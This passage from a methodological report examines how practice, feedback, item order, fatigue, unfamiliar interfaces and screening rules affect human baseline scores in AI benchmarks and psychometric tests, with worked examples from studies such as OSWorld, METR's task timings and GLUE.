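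Participants in the 2021 study had twice as many puzzles and scored higher. All 40 of that study's puzzles came from the training set, so its score should be compared with the 76.2% on that set, which leaves a gap of 7.6 points. In the example, going from five puzzles to ten adds 3 points for the fast learner and 4.5 for the slow one, so at those rates the longer session would explain only part of the gap.

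But grid size is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Johnson and colleagues used only puzzles with answer grids of at most 15 by 15 cells, while grids in the full set go up to 30 by 30. In the later study, training puzzles with larger grids were slightly harder. The later study also built on the earlier collection and gave some of its own participants ten puzzles, so the two averages don't cleanly separate long sessions from short ones.

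### What feedback adds

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of feedback directly in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts that continued the same passage, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, and participants had to pick the human one. Everybody saw a practice trial with explanatory comments and then judged 17 scored pairs, chosen at random for each person. A random half learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the others got no results until the end.

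People who received feedback answered correctly 65.1% of the time, and people who didn't answered correctly 55.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Only the feedback group improved during the session. Their log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.053 per trial (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.079).

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Statisticians use them because adding equal steps never pushes a probability above 100%. Near a 50% success rate, a step of 0.053 raises the rate by about 1.3 percentage points. At 0.053 per trial, a person who started at 55% would reach about 74% sixteen trials later. Actual results vary a good deal from trial to trial, so the steady climb is an approximation, and the data cannot show where it would level off.

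In the group without feedback, the estimated change was −0.012 per trial, with a confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.010. Even the upper limit is about a fifth of the feedback group's rate. A larger sample might reveal a small improvement, but probably not one as large as the feedback group's.

The participants' mistakes help to explain the difference. Most people found the AI's text easier to read, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback weakened this assumption. Without feedback, people had no reason to doubt it, and they did worst, below chance, on the pairs where they felt most certain. Milička and colleagues also found that frequent users of AI tools were no better at the task than people who rarely used them. The frequent users had seen plenty of AI text, but in everyday use people are seldom told whether a text came from a machine.

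People who retake ability tests improve even without feedback, so feedback can't always be necessary. It is probably less necessary when people can check their own answers. In a grid puzzle, solvers can test a proposed rule against all the example pairs and see whether it fails before submitting an answer. People trying to spot AI text can't check two paragraphs of Czech prose this way. If so, explicit feedback should matter most in tests of judgement, such as spotting AI text or rating the quality of an argument, and less for puzzles with worked examples.

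Feedback also affects comparisons with AI. People who are told after each item whether they were right collect labelled examples over the session. A model that answers each item in a separate conversation gets none, so the human average reflects some training on the test that the model never had.

### How to estimate learning from test results

A plot of success rate against item position can rise even when nobody learns, because weaker participants may drop out. Suppose half of a group solves 80% of items throughout the session and the other half solves 40%. The group's success rate on the first item is 60%. If half of the weaker participants quit before the last item, the success rate on that item will be about 67%.

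A better method is a regression that accounts for the person, the item and the position together:

log-odds of success = ability of the person − difficulty of the item + d × position of the item

Here d is the learning per item, not the effect size d. The ability term accounts for dropouts, because it compares people with their own earlier performance, and the difficulty term accounts for chance differences in which items people get. Milička and colleagues' figure of 0.053 comes from a similar regression, which included the person, the position, and measures of each text pair's style and readability. Johnson and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to their grid puzzles, allowing for differences between people and between puzzles, and found that puzzles that took more words to describe were harder.

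A researcher who uses a single value of d assumes that people learn as much from the tenth item as from the first, which the learning curves make doubtful. With enough data, the researcher can estimate a separate value for each item position, or model the effect as declining exponentially.

#### Models of learning during a test

Without the last term, the equation is the Rasch model, a standard formula in testing that has only ability and difficulty. Psychometricians have extended it to include learning. *A dynamic generalization of the Rasch model* (1991) treats a single item as several, so that the item can be easier for someone who has already given three correct answers than for someone who has given none. Verguts and De Boeck (2000), in *A Rasch model for detecting learning while solving an intelligence test*, developed this family of models further and applied it to a computerized intelligence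 test. They found that people learned during the test, possibly at different rates. This fits the shift in strategy that earlier researchers saw on Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion test.

If people do learn at different rates, a short session underrates slow starters the most, even though some of them may end up as good as anyone else. An average of d hides this difference, which matters for comparisons with AI.

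Lozano and Revuelta (2021), in *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model*, ask what people are learning as well as how much. Their model breaks each item into the mental operations it requires and counts how often a person has already used each one:

current difficulty of an operation = starting difficulty − (gain per use × number of earlier uses)

The fullest version of the model has one learning gain for using an operation in an item the person got right and another for using it in an item the person got wrong. Lozano and Revuelta fitted it to the answers of 536 people on a 15-item test of subtracting fractions, which involved five operations. The difficulty of the operation that was hardest at the start fell by 0.72 on the log-odds scale after each use in a correct answer and by 0.68 after each use in a wrong one. A drop of 0.72 would raise a person's chance of success from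 50% to about 67%.

Other operations got harder, one regardless of whether people had answered correctly and two only after mistakes. Lozano and Revuelta attributed this to fatigue or lost attention. In a model that ignored practice, the operation that was hardest at the start ranked only third hardest, because the model averaged its difficulty for people new to it with its difficulty after they had used it several times.

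#### Why one fixed order defeats the method

The regression can separate learning from item difficulty only if different people see the same item at different positions. If everybody gets the items in the same order, item 12 is always the twelfth, and there is no way to calculate whether people did well on it because they had learned or because it is easy.

If d is raised by 0.1, people seem to learn faster. But if the first item is also made harder by 0.1, the second by 0.2, the third by 0.3 and so on, the added difficulty exactly cancels the extra learning, and the equation predicts the same answers as before. The results therefore can't distinguish faster learning on harder items from slower learning on easier ones.

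Papadopoulos, Güçlü and Güçlütürk (2025), in *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision*, report this problem in their own study. Eight sighted people looked for objects in scenes made of dots of light, similar to what a visual implant might produce. The researchers compared two ways of turning photographs into dots, using 76 images for each. All participants saw each method's images in the same order.

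Across both methods, the log-odds of finding an object that was present rose by 0.11 per ten trials (95% interval −0.04 to 0.26). One method also seemed to lose some of its advantage as the session went on. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not treat either result as evidence about learning or fatigue, because each image always appeared at the same position in the session, so the effects of position and image can't be separated.

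Their software still produced estimates, and numbers like these could easily mislead other researchers. The program treated the images' difficulties as random variation with no trend from early to late, which allowed it to attribute a trend to position. With only one order, the data can't confirm that assumption. Lozano and Revuelta's model has a similar weakness. It assumes one order for all 536 people and separates learning from difficulty by treating the five operations as the only things that make an item hard. If the later fraction items were harder for some other reason, the model's estimates could wrongly show fatigue.

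Many tests also put their easy items first, so success falls from beginning to end even if people are learning throughout. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each person. Where the order has to stay roughly the same, as in a game whose levels build on each other, the team could start some people at a later point, though they would miss what the early items teach.

#### How fatigue can hide learning

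Shuffling doesn't separate learning from fatigue, because both depend on how long a person has been working. If learning adds 0.05 to the log-odds with each item and fatigue takes away 0.05, d comes out as zero. The regression can't distinguish this case from one in which neither learning nor fatigue occurred.

Response times may help a little in measuring learning. In the simulated-vision study, people became 4.6% faster per ten trials with one method and perhaps 2.8% faster with the other, while their accuracy showed no reliable change. They may have become more skilled, or they may have wanted to finish. The fixed order also affects these figures.

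A break halfway through the session is more informative. Rest should relieve tiredness without teaching people anything new, so if scores jump after the break, fatigue had probably been hiding some of the learning. A control group that works without a break would show how much of the jump came from the rest.

Fatigue and boredom also limit how much a team can lengthen a session to get closer to the plateau. LeGris and colleagues began with ten puzzles per person and cut the number to five after the first 241 people to reduce dropouts. That choice probably kept more of the weaker or less patient solvers in the sample, but it gave everyone less time to learn. A team that wants to keep those solvers and still give people time to learn could split twenty items over two short sittings and report the score at each position.

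## What does an unfamiliar interface or answer format cost people?

People new to a test can lose time or marks while they learn to use its interface and answer in the required format.

In studies of school tests, moving from paper to a computer has lowered average scores by between almost nothing and about a quarter of a standard deviation. The largest drop is roughly the size of the gain people make when they retake an ability test in an alternate form. In benchmarks for computer use and programming, an unfamiliar interface seems to slow people down more than it reduces their accuracy.

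### How to tell the two costs apart

People who have trouble with an interface mostly lose time. They hesitate, click on the wrong things and take more actions than the task needs, and some quit before submitting anything. The trouble should be worst at the beginning, and a separate test of computer skill should predict who has the most trouble.

Someone who knows the answer but can't express it in the required format usually finishes at a normal speed and submits something nearly right. These errors cluster on items with the awkward format, and the same people do better when they can answer another way. But a person who has misread the question also submits a wrong answer at a normal speed, so researchers need some record of what people were trying to do to distinguish the two cases.

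Both problems appear in *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on an Android phone. Two software engineers had one attempt at each task. Most of their errors came from misreading the task or from small slips, such as typing the wrong file extension. Others occurred because they couldn't work out an unfamiliar screen the first time. With only two people, the study can identify causes of error but can't reliably measure how much they lower human scores. The slips are arguably fair to count, because a user who asks a phone assistant for one type of file and gets another has reason to complain.

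### Paper tests and computer tests

The best measurements come from schools, where researchers can give the same questions on paper and on a computer. In *Does it Matter if I Take My Mathematics Test on Computer?*, Bennett, Braswell and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned US eighth-graders to answer 26 maths questions in one of these two formats. Both groups had first answered 20 questions on paper and scored almost the same (12.4 and 12.3). The computer group then took a tutorial in which they practised clicking, shading areas, correcting errors and typing answers.

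Despite the tutorial, the computer group averaged 198 points and the paper group 202, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a system that matched the computer group's average would outscore only about 44% of the paper group.

Several details suggest that the interface was partly responsible. Students who were better with computers did better on the computer test, even after Bennett and colleagues allowed for their maths scores on paper. Scores were also more spread out on the computer, as they would be if the interface held some students back much more than others. Many of the multiple-choice questions, where students only had to click on an option, were harder on screen too, so the answer format can't explain the whole gap. Another 56 students are missing from the results because of technology problems, so the average score doesn't reflect how those problems affected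 them.

A companion study, *Does it Matter if I Take My Writing Test on Computer?* (Horkay and Bennett), reports a similar pattern for writing. Students' familiarity with computers predicted how well they wrote online, after controlling for how well they wrote on paper.

An awkward tool doesn't always lower scores. Gallagher, Bennett and Laitusis (2000), in *Detecting Construct-Irrelevant Variance in an Open-Ended, Computerized Mathematics Task*, studied a question type for a US graduate admissions test in which people build mathematical expressions with a mouse and an on-screen palette. People took parallel tests on paper and on computer, plus a test of how well they could enter and edit expressions. Some reported mechanical difficulties and said they preferred paper, but the researchers found no statistical evidence that the tool had distorted scores. Complaints about an interface are therefore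 a reason to measure its effect on scores, but are weak evidence of that effect on their own.

#### Does the cost fade with experience?

In 2015 and 2016, Massachusetts gave the same state exam on paper in some schools and online in others. Backes and Cowan (2018), in *Is the Pen Mightier than the Keyboard?*, estimated that testing online lowered scores by 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in English. The districts that chose online testing were higher-achieving, Backes told FutureEd, so he and Cowan had to compare similar students. In English, students who already had low scores lost the most.

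*How does phasing out paper-and-pencil tests affect student performance?* reports that the penalty in the second year was about a third of its first-year size in maths and half in English, and gives familiarity as the likely reason. That would leave a penalty of about 0.03 standard deviations in maths and 0.12 in English. Schools may also have become better at running the tests, so students' own learning may not explain all of the improvement.

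IES's *The Distributional Implications of Computer-based Testing on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, the US Education Department's summary of the same research project, reports that a later Massachusetts test showed only small differences between paper and computer. South Carolina's switch to online testing brought smaller penalties than Massachusetts's first switch, but they lasted into the third year. A benchmark team can't assume that the penalty measured on one interface will be the same on another, or that it will disappear by a second session.

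Some of the loss in performance may have little to do with unfamiliarity. *Making sense of mode effects* (Sweiry, 2025), a review for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, cites three meta-analyses in which people understood texts 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations less well on a screen than on paper. In one, the gap grew between 2000 and 2017, while people got more used to screens, but another found no change over time. One explanation for the gap is that scrolling makes it harder to remember where things are on the page.

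Sweiry also distinguishes four stages at which a computer can change a test: how it presents the information, what thinking it requires, how people respond, and how easily they can revise an answer. For example, students can scribble on a diagram when working on paper and rearrange their text when working on a computer. Gains at one stage can offset losses at another, so two versions of a test may have the same average score even though some items are much harder in one of them.

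SSTUWA, a teachers' union in Western Australia, describes a study of 263 science students in Perth. The students scored about 7% higher on easy questions when they used a computer, but about 12% higher on hard questions when they used paper. They were already used to learning on their own devices, so more practice with the device might not help them much on the hard questions.

All these effects are flaws in the comparison when the test is of maths or reading, because the score isn't supposed to represent computer skill. They would belong in the score on a test of office work, since office workers have to read from a screen and type every day.

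### When the medium changes which group does better

The answer format can change which of two groups scores higher. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Serpell published a comparison of children in Zambia and England who copied patterns in several media. The English children did better with pencil and paper, the Zambian children did better with wire, and the two groups did about equally well with clay. Children in Zambia commonly made toys from wire, while the English children had more experience of drawing.

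Serpell measured the effect of the medium directly by giving the same kind of task in each medium. If he had used only paper, the results would have looked like a difference in how well the children perceived patterns. The children's unequal experience of drawing would be a flaw if the claim were about perception, but a legitimate cause of the difference if the claim were about who can draw patterns.

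Horkay and Bennett point out that if many students write better on a computer and many others write better on paper, testing everyone in one medium underestimates what the group could do. The same should hold for human baselines in AI tests. Letting people choose how to answer might give a fairer estimate of what they can do, if answers in each format can be scored.

### Doctors who had to type

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared AMIE, Google's conversational AI system for medical diagnosis, with primary care doctors. Actors playing patients each had two text-chat consultations, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. The actors had instructions to finish within 20 minutes. AMIE diagnosed the cases more accurately than the doctors did and got better ratings on most aspects of the conversation.

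The doctors received instructions and sample scenarios and held pilot consultations to get used to the interface. That probably removed most of the trouble with operating it, but typing is still slower than talking. A doctor who speaks 150 words a minute and types 40, for example, can type only about a quarter as many words in the same time, which leaves less room for follow-up questions or reassurance. The doctor also can't hear a cough or see that a patient is in pain.

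The paper acknowledges that text chat was unfamiliar to the doctors but did not measure how this affected their performance. Typing could easily have lowered the doctors' empathy ratings. Its effect on their diagnoses is less obvious, since a slower exchange also gives a doctor more time to think. Researchers could measure these effects by having the same doctors hold some of the consultations by voice and comparing both sets with AMIE's.

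In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE later held text conversations with real patients who had urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic, while a doctor supervised in real time. The conversations triggered no safety alerts, and evaluators rated AMIE's communication highly. The study tested whether the system was practical and safe, so it doesn't show how much typing handicapped the doctors in the earlier comparison.

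The 2024 comparison is reasonably fair for a service that treats patients by chat, because typing is part of the job. The chat window is a flaw if the comparison is used to claim that AMIE consults better than a doctor in a clinic.

### Students using software for the first time

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing an image. Its human baseline came from computer science students who had basic software skills but had not used these programs or seen the tasks before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. People tested the same way on 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark that uses only websites, completed 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds.

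Xie and colleagues say that the students were unfamiliar with the software but don't estimate what difference this made. They take the lower score as a sign that the tasks are more demanding. Epoch AI, a research organisation, suspects that many of the longest times came from people learning programs such as the image editor GIMP. Neither group timed practised users on the same tasks, so Epoch AI's explanation is an informed guess.

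A rough calculation supports the guess about time. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) worked out the fewest steps each task needs, and Epoch AI gives the median as six. Dividing the median time of 112 seconds by six gives nearly 19 seconds for each click or text entry. Some of that time went on reading the instructions, and a task with the median time need not have the median number of steps, but people must still have spent much of the time looking around and working out what to do.

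It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused many of the failures. The students solved 73.5% of the tasks in GIMP, an image editor, and VS Code, a code editor, but only 70.5% of those that used a web browser, a media player or an email program. If unfamiliar software were the main cause of failure, the image editor and the code editor would probably have been harder than the browser. This is weak evidence because the tasks differed in other ways, but Epoch AI also attributes the students' errors to ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks and low motivation.

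AI agents have since passed the students' score. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents exceeded 85% by July 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, an updated version released a year earlier. The update changed most of the task instructions and scoring programs, so the students and the agents did not take quite the same test. Epoch AI found that in about 30% of the tasks, agents could replace much of the clicking with short programs, avoiding the interface that slowed people down.

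The students' inexperience is a flaw if the benchmark is used to compare agents with office workers who use these programs every day, though it would be appropriate if the benchmark were meant to measure how well people and agents cope with new software. The successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 much longer tasks, and Epoch AI puts the median time a skilled person needs for them at about 1.6 hours.

#### A measured second attempt

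In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what OSWorld did not. They had people do 140 tasks on copies of seven kinds of website. Each person attempted a task with only the instruction, then repeated it as soon as the site had reset. People also did a version of each task in which something on the site went wrong, such as the site showing a "Saved" message for a change it had not saved.

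| Website | Solved, first attempt | Solved, second attempt | Median time, first attempt | Median time, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 76.4% | 80.7% | 75.7 s | 32.3 s |
| With something going wrong | 66.4% | 75.0% | 82.0 s | 39.7 s |

On the normal sites, people solved 4.3 percentage points more tasks at the second attempt and took 57% less time. The median number of recorded actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, fell by only 28%, from 37 to 26.5. Most of the time saved therefore came from acting faster, presumably because people no longer had to read the instruction and search the page.

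The gain reflects more than familiarity with the interface, because people repeated the identical task and could remember how they had solved it. First attempts also involved some familiarity with the site, because each site had 20 tasks and anyone who did several would have come to know it.

A correction of 4.3 points is modest for a benchmark that counts solved tasks, but it can matter in a close comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent in the study, solved 72.1% of tasks on the normal sites. People led it by 4.3 points on their first attempt and by 8.6 on their second, although the agent was scored on all 519 tasks in the benchmark and people on only 140. If practice on OSWorld also added 4.3 points, the students' score would rise to about 77%, still well below 85%. This correction could be too small, because regular users might improve more than people who repeat a task.

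The effect is far larger for a benchmark that measures how long people take. First-time users needed more than twice as long to do the same work.

### Contractors who didn't know the code

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human completion times to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. If people are slow because they lack experience with a task, the task counts as longer, and a model that completes it looks more capable.

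*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tested how much familiarity matters on real work from one of METR's code repositories. The repository's maintainers, who knew the code well, fixed several issues, and outside contractors attempted some of the same ones. Maintainers then scored the results as they would any proposed change, giving 1 to work that was ready to use, 0.75 to work with trivial flaws and 0.25 to work that needed minor changes first.

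| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

According to METR's summary, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as repository maintainers to resolve issues. The researchers measured this directly, but on only four issues, so the range is a poor guide to other repositories. Little of the gap seems to come from the interface or the answer format. The contractors lacked knowledge of the project and its tools, and had to find out, for example, what DVC, a program used in the repository, was.

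The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and contractors 93 minutes. The models of early 2025 failed it in about 30 attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but was to be expected for a 93-minute one. METR concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone new to a project than to that of an insider. The contractors' unfamiliarity therefore belongs in the baseline if the alternative to the AI is a new contractor. If the alternative is the maintainer, it is a serious flaw because it makes the AI look better by comparison.

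Staff at METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts at its main set of tasks and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task recorded as taking ten minutes could therefore include as little as two and a half minutes of work on the task itself. For its shortest tasks, some of which take under two seconds, METR built a separate web app and started the clock only after people had read the general instructions.

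METR also calculates task lengths only from successful attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a lack of expertise. This keeps people who gave up from distorting the times, but it also excludes anyone who failed because a tool was unfamiliar.

METR has since expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It still recruits outside professionals, who must pass a qualification task in the relevant field and average about five years of experience. Most of the tasks need little outside context, which reduces the disadvantage of being new to a project. It also makes them less like ordinary jobs, where a fix that takes five minutes for someone who knows the project can take a newcomer an hour longer.

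## What should practice items and tutorials teach, and what should they leave out?

Practice should teach people to use a test's interface and answer format without teaching them the ability the test measures. This is hard with practice items (unscored items that people answer before the test), because an item that shows people how to respond usually also shows them a way to solve it.

### How a warm-up item can give away a rule

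In a matrix puzzle, the solver looks at a three-by-three grid with the last cell missing and picks the missing cell from eight options. Suppose a test includes this one:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | one white dot | two grey dots | three black dots |
| Middle row | two black dots | three white dots | one grey dot |
| Bottom row | three grey dots | one black dot | ? |

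Each row has cells with one, two and three dots, and one cell each in white, grey and black. The missing cell must therefore have two white dots. Someone new to these puzzles has to discover that every row contains a complete set.

A team could warm people up with a grid that has a black star in every cell except the blank one. By picking the option with a black star, they learn where the gap is, that only one option is right and how to submit an answer. The item teaches them almost nothing about the rules of the scored puzzles.

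The team could instead use a grid with a circle, a square and a triangle in every row, in a different order each time. That grid looks nothing like the dot puzzle and contains none of its answers, but people solve it with the same rule. Sommer and Arendasy's evidence on surface features suggests that much of what people learn from it would carry over to the dots. If 30% of people would not find the rule on their own, and half of the scored puzzles depend on it, this warm-up could raise the average score by up to 15 percentage points.

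The star grid may also lead people to expect puzzles with only one thing to notice, so that they pick an option with two dots and overlook the colour.

A team that is unsure how much its warm-up reveals can randomly give half its participants the star grid and the rest the shapes grid. If the shapes group does better only on puzzles with the complete-set rule, the warm-up revealed that rule. If the shapes group does better on all the puzzles, it probably learned something more general, such as comparing the rows before looking at the options.

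RAVEN, a 2019 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, consists of computer-generated matrix puzzles. The college students in its human baseline first practiced on puzzles with one fixed layout, in which only one rule involved any change. The scored puzzles combined several rules and used all the benchmark's layouts, and the students solved about 84% of them. The students had seen in practice what a rule looks like, but they had to work out how rules combine. This design better supports claims about combining familiar kinds of rule than claims about discovering new ones.

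### What do professional testing standards say?

Testing organisations generally want people to see sample questions. The main US reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations (AERA, APA and NCME) publish jointly. Under the 2014 edition, developers should provide practice or sample questions where appropriate, with an example of each item format. Under the *Code of Fair Testing Practices* (2004), which NCME distributes, developers should give schools and other test users representative questions or practice tests, along with directions and answer sheets.

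*A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*, by Cizek, Schmid and colleagues (2016), covers exams for professional licences. They count practice materials, like the test items, as part of a test's development, and ask for reasonable preparation materials to be free. ETS, a large US testing organisation, advises also showing test-takers scoring rubrics and sample responses where possible.

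These recommendations help make scores comparable. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* (2020) lists unequal familiarity with item formats and tools as a threat to comparing students, even on the same test. But the National Academies warn that a test can become less valid when students practise on the actual items or learn tricks that raise scores without improving the skill.

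The validity chapter of the joint *Standards*, which APA co-publishes, covers the risks that a test measures something outside its construct or misses part of it. A puzzle score partly reflects skill with the grid editor if people get too little practice, and it stops measuring their ability to discover rules if they get too much.

Exam standards mostly deal with comparisons between people, who can all receive the same materials. A benchmark team that follows these standards makes its human participants more comparable with one another, but not necessarily with a model.

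### Should people see sample items or only the controls?

Training people only in the controls, as LeGris and colleagues largely did, reveals the least about the tasks, so it suits a test of how people handle something new.

A tutorial that teaches only the controls doesn't suit a test where the controls are easy but the meaning of the answers is unclear. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured human performance on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks for AI. One task, QQP, shows two questions from the website Quora and asks whether they are paraphrases. Clicking "yes" or "no" is easy, but the correct labels follow conventions that are hard to guess. "How do you prepare for a job interview?" counts as a paraphrase of a question about preparing for a first job interview. A question about finding good hotels near a Chennai railway station doesn't count as a paraphrase of one about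 the best places to eat in Chennai.

Nangia and Bowman gave workers brief instructions and 20 practice items per task. On QQP the workers reached 80.4%, and BERT, a language model trained on 364,000 examples of the task, reached 89.3%. The researchers said they had struggled to write short instructions that matched the labels.

When retrained on much smaller samples, BERT scored 77.8% with 1,000 examples and 75.4% with 500, both below the workers. Its lead on this task therefore depended on having far more training examples, although even 500 is 25 times as many as the workers had.

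On the question pairs where all five workers agreed, BERT's lead shrank from 8.9 points to 3.1. These pairs are easier for everybody, but the workers gained nine points on them and BERT only about three. This suggests that unclear conventions had lowered the workers' scores considerably. More sample items would probably have helped, mostly by teaching the workers the labellers' conventions rather than improving their reading.

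### How many practice items, and how hard?

Published baselines vary widely in the number of practice items. *SuperGLUE* (2019), the harder successor to GLUE, gave workers up to 30 per task. *CLUE* (2020), a Chinese counterpart, gave its annotators 30 to 50. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) gave people four practice images, two real and two AI-generated, before 20 scored ones.

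In a more elaborate recent example, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and AI models work out an order from separate clues. The human participants judged which of two objects a group of aliens preferred. If the aliens prefer a kite to a lamp and a lamp to a shoe, they must also prefer the kite to the shoe.

| Study | Practice items | Feedback during practice |
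|---|---|---|
| Nangia and Bowman (GLUE) | 20 per task | Correct labels, at the click of a button |
| *SuperGLUE* | Up to 30 per task | Correct label after each item |
| *CLUE* | 30–50 | Correct labels, then discussion with other annotators |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | 4 | Right or wrong after each item |
| Russin and colleagues, first experiment | 20 in three stages, then 100 training trials | Right or wrong after each training trial |

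The right number of practice items depends on how quickly people learn. In the earlier example, the invented slow learner's success rate rises from 50% towards 70%. If practice items teach as much as scored ones, this person starts the scored test at about 57% after two practice items, 63% after five and almost 70% after twenty. A pilot group can show roughly where scores level off on a new test.

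By contrast, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave people very little practice. Each person had two practice items, then read one scored sentence and answered one question about it. Ten people answered each question, for 5,380 answers in all. Nobody could learn from one scored sentence to the next, so the scores are close to how people perform when they first see the task, but every answer comes from someone with almost no experience of it.

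The difficulty of practice items matters as much as their number. Easy items are enough to teach the response format, and harder ones encourage people to look for strategies. In Russin and colleagues' study, people first did ten practice trials with only two objects and no clues, then five with a single clue to read, and finally five in which they had to combine clues. Separating the stages lets a team see which one people find difficult, and drop the last one if combining clues is the ability it wants to test.

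### Should practice include feedback or worked solutions?

Without feedback, a participant can misunderstand the task throughout practice and carry the mistake into the test. In the Czech experiment on spotting AI-written text, only people who received feedback improved. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* gave feedback only on its four practice images, to keep people from learning during the test. Russin and colleagues also stopped giving feedback when the test began.

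Feedback can also range from a bare answer to a full explanation. GLUE workers saw only the correct label, so they could see whether they were wrong but not why. For QQP, they would have had to infer the convention from 20 examples. CLUE annotators also saw the correct labels, but could then discuss their mistakes until they felt confident. They probably understood the conventions better, but discussion can also spread good strategies through the group.

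A worked solution reveals the most about how to solve a task. Before the final practice stage, Russin and colleagues showed people an example of how to combine clues. In the later test, people were slower and less accurate when the two objects were further apart in an unfamiliar order. The researchers took this as evidence of step-by-step reasoning, since connecting objects that are further apart takes more steps.

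People had already seen an example of step-by-step reasoning and done five exercises in it. The result is good evidence that people reason this way once they have been shown how, and weaker evidence that they would have chosen the method themselves. Russin and colleagues also ran an experiment with only brief instructions and no practice problems, but they used written statements about animals' weights and asked a different question, so that experiment can't show how much the worked example mattered.

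A worked solution matters more when a study compares how people and models reason than when it only measures how many problems people can solve, because the solution may teach people the pattern the researchers are looking for. In a test of discovering rules, it is safer to explain why an answer was invalid (for example, a grid had one row too many) without explaining how to find the right one.

### Where should practice items come from?

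The human baselines for GLUE, SuperGLUE and CLUE all used practice items from the development sets, labelled examples separate from the test. This shows people realistic items and the right labelling conventions without revealing any scored answers. The practice items may not fully match the test, however, as Nangia and Bowman report that the development and test sets differ in character for some GLUE tasks.

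Even when practice and scored items are separate, practice can teach people the scored rules if the whole pool uses the same few rules, as with the shapes and the dots. A puzzle team should check that no puzzle appears twice and also compare the rule in each practice item with the rules in the scored items. Practice items from another source make this overlap less likely, but they can mislead people about what the test will be like.

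Russin and colleagues used 12 practice images that did not appear in the main tasks, so participants could not carry over remembered answers about what the aliens liked. Participants could still learn the method during practice, because practice and test used the same kind of inference.

### Quizzes and pass marks

For a baseline, a comprehension quiz is usually a better check than a pass mark on practice items. The quiz tests whether people have understood the instructions, whereas a pass mark also excludes people who understand the task but are bad at it.

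Some quizzes are used mainly to teach. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, participants got immediate feedback and had to answer every question correctly before continuing. LeGris and colleagues also allowed unlimited tries. Russin and colleagues were stricter, giving four quizzes of four questions each and requiring full marks within two attempts. A first failure sent people back to the relevant instructions, and a second ended their participation. However, people who repeatedly scored below 70% on the practice trials could still continue.

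GLUE had a pass mark of 65%, or 13 of the 20 practice items. Nangia and Bowman deliberately set it low to encourage a reasonable effort. It could not have been a serious filter, because workers could look at the correct labels and then change their answers. Even a worker who guessed without looking would pass about 13% of the time on a task with two equally likely answers. SuperGLUE was much more selective, admitting only workers who had done at least five practice items and scored at or above the median of all workers.

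### Do pass marks inflate the human baseline?

A pass mark can raise a baseline even if nobody learns anything, because it removes people who would have scored badly. The researchers then compare the AI system with a better group than the one they recruited.

If practice and test scores both follow bell curves, the size of this effect is simple to estimate:

rise in the average = r × m

Here r is the correlation between practice scores and test scores, and m is how far the average practice score of the people who passed is above the whole group's average, in standard deviations. The table applies the formula to three levels of exclusion, assuming correlations of 0.3 and 0.5.

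| Share of people removed | Rise if r = 0.3 | Rise if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest 12% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Weakest 21% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weakest half | 0.24 | 0.40 |

These levels are realistic. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how well people can predict an AI's decisions, and removed anyone who failed a practice session or a quiz. Of 531 recruits, 465 passed all the screening, so it removed 12%. In Russin and colleagues' first experiment, 13 of 65 people did not finish, and 11 of the other 52, or 21%, failed the quizzes. SuperGLUE's median rule removes roughly half.

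At a correlation of 0.5, the median rule raises the average score about as much as retaking an identical test. The true correlation may be lower, because a short practice session is a noisy measure of skill. But GLUE and SuperGLUE report the majority vote of five workers on each item, which normally beats a typical individual, so SuperGLUE's human figure is a poor guide to how an average person would score.

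The human baseline was more useful for judging how much room models still had to improve, because capable, careful people are a sensible comparison for that purpose. Even so, the benchmark doesn't apply one standard to all its tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that the human figures for four of the ten tasks came from earlier papers, so the median rule and the training applied only to the other six.

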